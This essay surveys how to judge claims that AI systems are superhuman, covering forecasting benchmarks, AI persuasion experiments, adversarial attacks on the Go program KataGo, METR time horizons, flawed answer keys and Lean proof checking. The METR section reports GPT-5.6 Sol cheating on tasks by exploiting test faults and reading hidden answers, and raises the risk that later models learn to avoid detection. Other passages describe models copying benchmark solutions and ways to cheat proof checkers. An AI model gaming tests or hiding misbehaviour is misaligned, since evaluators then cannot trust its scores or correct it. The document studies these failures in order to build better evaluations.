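ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts.

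Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or mostly repeating market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the organisers give entrants the market's probability from ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting this probability unchanged would score 70.9 on these questions, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the market's probability and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying would have.

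Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copier, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, so both seem to have added something. Dominus also compared 527 entries with a more recent price, from the day forecasts were due, and found that none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. This was a harder test, because no entrant had been given that price. Still, a long record of accurate forecasts proves little if a simple method with the same information would have done as well.

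The forecasts in a good record must also have been made before anyone knew the answers. Several papers claim that language models beat superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not consider these results conclusive, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

### Persuasion measured in donations

An evaluator can count how much money two people each raised, even if judges disagree about which of them argued better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with the AI, a text conversation with a canvasser, or a control chat about a neutral topic.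 Participants did not know whether their partner was human. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Participants gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser. The 14.7-point difference had a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1, with 1,528 people in the AI group and 1,019 in the canvasser group. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on donations from either kind of conversation.

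The comparison with canvassers does not show that the AI is better than the best human persuaders, but the same paper's earlier experiments come closer to showing this. Participants in these experiments rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across two of the experiments, the researchers made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, and none was higher than the AI average.

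Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Writing fast is part of the capability under the outcome criterion, but anyone claiming superhuman persuasion should state that it depends on unrestricted text chat. The donations study is also limited, because its participants were survey-takers talking to strangers and could give at most £1.

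### A novice among experts

The persuasion experiments also show why it is risky to judge experts by their arguments. Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An evaluator who cannot follow an AI's reasoning may be equally easy to mislead.

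The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses a human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice has to choose between two experts who disagree, but does not know enough to judge the question directly. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other supposed experts
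3. assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal qualifications
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

A novice who doesn't understand two experts' arguments can still notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise. It is weaker evidence when the experts are AI systems that can answer objections fluently whether or not they are right. Agreement among experts adds little if they all took their view from the same source, and the same concern applies to language models trained on similar text. Third-party assessments help only if the novice has reason to trust the assessors.

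A novice can use evidence of a source's interests to decide which claims to examine more closely, but not to settle whether those claims are true. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up. But its complaint about the outdated human forecasts is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the point.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even if they couldn't judge the expert's earlier answers when they were given, because a statement that a novice can't assess at one time can, he points out, be easy to check at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a particular day in 2130. Only someone with specialist knowledge can assess it now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it is true. People can therefore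 learn that astronomers know how to predict eclipses without learning any astronomy.

A record of success can be evidence of ability even in a system that nobody understands. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the successes were to achieve by luck or by a simple rule. A few correct eclipse predictions, each giving the place and the minute, are better evidence than years of correct predictions that the sun will rise. The record is most useful when a new question resembles those the system has already answered.

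### When the record does not carry over

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but it is unclear how far this extends to other kinds. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Causal questions, such as whether that party's policies would cause the crash, are even harder to score because history happens only once. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed. This gives clear answers about the game, but skill at forecasting it might not transfer to real economies.

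Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Some experts reply that good forecasters sometimes get a run of questions wrong because the answers are linked. If AI improves faster than expected, many forecasts fail together, so a hundred such questions may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. The calculation for chess games has the same weakness whenever one cause can decide many results.

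A record of long-term decisions may take too long to build. If a system recommends one major strategy every five years and each takes five years to play out, 300 results would take 1,500 years. An evaluator could collect results faster by asking about shorter periods, but good results over four months are weak evidence that the system's decisions will turn out well over four decades.

Rare events cause a related difficulty. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance. One forecaster correctly says 1% every time, while another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and in that case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. An evaluator would need many more events to tell the forecasters apart confidently, and may not be able to wait for them if the events are disasters.

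### Tasks that leave no room for skill

Some tasks cannot reveal superhuman ability however many results an evaluator collects. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons. A task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Predicting a fair coin is an example of the second kind. The best strategy is to say 50% every time, which would give a superintelligence and a child the same Brier score of 0.25.

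Chaotic systems are a more realistic example. Small errors in measuring their starting conditions grow exponentially, so better measurement extends the forecast only slightly. If errors doubled every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only about 20 days. Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Hindustan Times reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. A superintelligence might still be better than people at predicting the long-run statistics of a chaotic system, even if it could not say whether it would rain on a given day next month.

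Skill does make some difference in forecasting world politics. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how much more a better forecaster could predict. The near-tie between AI systems and the Pros in 2026 might mean that their abilities are similar, or that both are close to the limit of what anyone could predict on those questions, in which case a much more capable system would get almost the same score.

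## How can a winning record mislead?

Even a winning record too long to be luck may support the wrong conclusion. The opponents may all have missed the same weakness, the system may have won by breaking the rules, the software around it may have changed its score, or the answer key may be wrong. Defenders of the outcome criterion reply that in each case the test specified the wrong outcome, and that the solution is to improve the test rather than look inside the system.

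### A weakness that nobody had tried

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines, which Go programmers count in *visits*. The paper estimates that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move, and that with 512 its Elo rating would be more than 600 points above the top human's.

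The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it fed positions into KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the numbers inside the network, and during games it could only place stones or pass. Because it began by playing at random, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

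The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked 99.9% of the time. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14%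 of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness, so several years of games had not revealed it.

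### Non-transitive strength and the worst case

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. Strength is *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and adding this to KataGo's estimated lead over the best human player would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above that player. The estimate of KataGo's strength also relies on adding up rating gaps. It comes from a chain of games between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

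A win rate is an average over the opponents a player has met, whereas *exploitability* measures the worst case. It is the score the best possible opponent would get against the player, minus the score that opponent would get against perfect play. Suppose someone always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. He wins every game against opponents who always play scissors. But an opponent who always plays paper would score 1 against him, compared with 0.5 against a perfect player, so his exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible. Someone who chooses each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

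Two perfect Go players who alternated colours would each average a score of 0.5. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits scores about 0.47 more than that, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47. Some other opponent might do even better, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for anyone to calculate the exact figure.

Researchers can check play exactly in smaller games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses exact solvers to test AlphaZero-style programs on the two-player games Connect Four and Chomp. It defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position, and notes that a program can win most of its games without meeting this standard.

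A superhuman player can have flaws, but a human can use this one to beat KataGo. The attack is consistent with the claim that KataGo beats the best humans when they play it as they would play each other, but it disproves the claim that KataGo beats any human, however well prepared.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using in December 2022, was to start 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against the repaired program, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the repair.

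For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The third repair tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misread large rings. The researchers replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program to roughly the level of the best humans. New adversaries beat this program and those produced by the other two repairs.

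| Program attacked | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
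| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other attacks were all variations on the ring attack. Humans find these variations much alike and equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to stop one could still fall for the next. The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, so training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that tests its blind spots.

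The attack on KataGo remains a standard example. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) cites it and describes a faster way to search for situations in which a strong program blunders, without training an adversary. The same problem has appeared in competitive Pokémon battles. *VGC-Bench* (2025) took the agents with the highest Elo ratings in four settings and trained a new opponent against each one, and all four opponents won about 100% of their matches. The best agent also won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong humans learned to beat it after enough games. These agents were not superhuman, so their weaknesses are less surprising than KataGo's, but they show that a rating based on first encounters can overstate how well a fixed program will do against opponents who learn from each game.

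### Wins by forbidden means

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the main measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for two hours.

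METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at two hours and *β* at 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with tasks in place of opponents. It hides a good deal of variation between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

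Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) introduced the tasks, it reported that only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March 2026 note, METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The horizons also apply mainly to software work. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

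In June 2026, METR published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the expected answer that the task was supposed to hide.

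| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives the lowest figure, which may be too low. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, and METR has no way of knowing how often. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

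METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. METR's other evidence included benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

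### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each task, passes on the model's replies, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The harness has greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players.

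In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

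The difference was even larger for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far more than it scored at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

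Both scores are valid. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, which makes it suitable for comparing them. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the model carries forward.

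Comparing scores across harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but the other 37 points came from changing the harness.

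Even 99.9% would not show that Astra is superhuman at these games. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline was only the median among people who finished each level. The testers were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, and the best human players might do much better than the median. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

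### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original maths problems that can take specialists hours or days. Expert mathematicians reviewed the problems before release. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The figure had reached 42% by the time the corrected version came out in June, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

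The 42% is not the share of correct answers that the old key marked wrong, because some corrections changed the wording of a problem and, by systems-analysis.ru's count, Epoch AI removed 12 of the original 350 problems. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. The old version was therefore still a fair guide to which model was better, but a much worse guide to how close the best models were to solving every problem, which matters more for a superhuman claim.

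Errors in the answer key also limit the score that a correct system can reach. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score 90%. A system that scores 95% must have matched at least half of the key's wrong answers. That would be a reason to suspect that it had seen the key, or that it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

OpenAI found similar problems in two benchmarks of programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In both, a model changes real software, and automatic tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of this selection, the percentage does not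 apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, and it recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, checked by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by experienced software engineers found 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

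The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound. So even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of these passes may have been good solutions to badly described tasks, but others may have been incomplete work that the tests failed to catch. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

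### Would better-specified outcomes be enough?

The defence of the outcome criterion works well for ARC-AGI-3, because an evaluator only has to name the harness along with the score. "GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter" and "GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness" then count as two different systems, each with its own result. OpenAI found the cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score by reading through its attempts, but the fault was in the harness, and rerunning the test with other settings was enough to confirm it.

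Faulty answer keys also call for a better test rather than insight into the system, because knowing how a model reached its answer would not correct the key. The model's written solution may still help. When the model disagrees with the key, a reviewer can check the solution's steps to find out whether the model or the key is wrong, using the solution as evidence about the problem rather than about the model's ability. This assumes that somebody can establish the right answer, which FrontierMath shows can be difficult even for the experts who wrote the questions.

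Testing outcomes can reveal a weakness in KataGo but cannot rule out others. Wang and colleagues found one by training an opponent and counting its wins, without needing to know how KataGo evaluates a position. No series of games can show that KataGo would beat every possible opponent, and each repaired version had a good record against the old attacks before it lost to a new one. An evaluator can make a more limited claim, such as that no adversary trained with a stated amount of computing power wins more than a stated share of games. Tseng and colleagues use the computing power needed for a successful attack as one of their measures of robustness.

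Wang and colleagues compared activity in KataGo's network on a ring position and on one that differed by a single stone. The clearest differences were in a few parts of one layer, and training against the attack changed the same parts. This suggests where to look for the fault, but it does not show that the network has no other faults.

Cheating is the hardest case for the reply. A defender can specify the outcome as "solves the task by permitted means", but the final answer may look the same whether the model solved the task or found the answer somewhere, so METR has to examine how the model worked. Automatic checks flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's written reasoning. None of this requires understanding the network's inner workings, so a defender might still call it a test of behaviour. But the evaluator is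 now deciding whether a result counts by how it came about, as the process criterion requires.

A defender could instead design tasks that leave no way to cheat. Nobody would then need to inspect the model's methods, but the designers would have to find every loophole before the model did. Inspection may also become less reliable. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and warned that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

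## Can a proof that nobody understands show ability?

A mathematical proof can be checked without an answer key, so there is no risk of a faulty key marking a correct proof wrong. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. Computers can now check the steps, so an AI system can convince experts that a theorem is true before any of them understands why.

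### Finding and checking

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which works. Anyone given the factors 1,009 and 1,013 can confirm them with one multiplication. The difference in work between finding the factors and checking them grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a human lifetime.

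The two factors are a *certificate*, an object that lets a weaker checker confirm an answer it could not have found. They do not show how the examinee got them. It may have invented a new method, used a huge amount of computing power, or copied the factors from a file.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether three colours are enough to colour a given map so that no two neighbouring countries match. With 50 countries, there are 3^50 ways to assign the colours, or about 7 × 10^23. A colouring that works is a certificate, and it is easy to check because 50 countries on a flat map have at most 144 pairs of neighbours. If the answer is "no", there may be no short certificate.

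Most computer scientists believe that some certificates are far harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve one problem in NP. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the AI's output so that experts could work out what the result means. Even if the disproof is right, finding a certificate may still be much harder than checking one.

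Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems built on this difference. Nobody knows the solutions, but each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about a later benchmark, point out that this approach is limited because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test. The organisers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems in the set have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026, they removed two problems because the checking programs were not reliable enough.

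### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions can confirm more than a checker who only reads a certificate. Suppose a colour-blind evaluator holds two balls that look identical to him, and an examinee claims that one is red and the other green. The evaluator puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the examinee could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the evaluator can be confident that the balls differ, even though he still can't see the difference, and he has good evidence that the examinee can see it.

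Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier.

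Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved around 1990 that such a verifier can check any answer a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than anyone could wait. For example, it can check a claim about which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

The method turns the claim into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points. If the prover gives a false polynomial, testing it at one point chosen at random from a million will expose it at least 99.99% of the time. The verifier usually cannot calculate the true value at that point, so it asks the prover to justify the value in the same way. Each round leaves a simpler claim, until the verifier can check one itself. The method requires a claim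 in exact mathematical form, which a business plan or a medical opinion does not have.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of the arrangements could occur in it, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole, so no such map exists. The computer's part was far too long for anyone to check by hand.

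The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can *survey* a traditional proof, meaning that they can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. People accepted it because they trusted the machine and the program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof to allow a kind of experiment, though he did not claim that the theorem was false.

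Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian who is a brilliant mathematician. Simon begins by publishing ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to print and says he has checked them himself. His colleagues accept the results because his reputation is so great. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon, although there may be better reasons to trust the computer.

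Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. He thought computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that mathematicians had always relied on empirical beliefs, such as that someone had done a long calculation correctly. Both replies seem right, but neither shows how far to trust a program written for a single theorem.

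Georges Gonthier reduced this problem in 2005 by rewriting the whole proof, including the calculations, so that a general-purpose proof checker called Coq could verify it. Readers still had to trust Coq, but other people had used it for many unrelated proofs. Simon's colleagues had only his record to go on, but a formal proof would have let them check each result without relying on that record.

### How Lean checks a proof

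Lean, the programming language and proof checker behind the AI proofs of 2026, works similarly to Coq. It treats a statement as a description of what would prove it, and a proof as an object that fits the description. For example, to prove that the square of every even number is even, the author must show that for any number 2*k*, some whole number doubled gives (2*k*)², and 2*k*² works. The proof object contains this number and a derivation of the equation, and a small program called the *kernel* checks both against fixed logical rules.

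People rarely write these objects by hand. They give Lean commands, or ask a language model to do so, and software builds the object. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this arrangement as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The model can guess and fail any number of times, because only the finished proof has to pass the check.

A proof may pass Lean's check and still establish the wrong thing. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this when writing a conjecture in Lean can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The original question may also be ambiguous. One of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems asks about the "density" of certain sets of numbers, and "density" has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem under one definition and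 proved the same part under another, while a third version remains open.

Readers also need to check which axioms the proof uses. An author can add an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, and that axiom could assert the theorem itself. An author can also leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and mathematicians normally allow three standard axioms.

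Finally, the proof checker itself needs checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written separate kernels in different languages, so that the kernels are unlikely to share a programming mistake. Agreement between them protects less against a flaw in the logical rules, since they all implement the same rules.

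Checking is harder when the author may be trying to cheat. A member of the Lean community (2025) recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for Lean proofs, other users immediately found ways to cheat it. Lean's developers now maintain a tool called Comparator to guard against such cheating. It isolates the submitted code and compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy. It then checks the axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. People still have to judge whether the theorem and definitions in the trusted copy are the ones they intended.

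### Three proofs from 2026

An accepted formal proof is strong evidence that the formal theorem is true. Other evidence is needed to establish whether this is the theorem people meant and whether the system found the proof by its own ability. In autumn 2026, AI companies or their employees announced three proofs related to the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

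#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version in Lean.

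In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one, which the proof does not settle. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. In one lemma, the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

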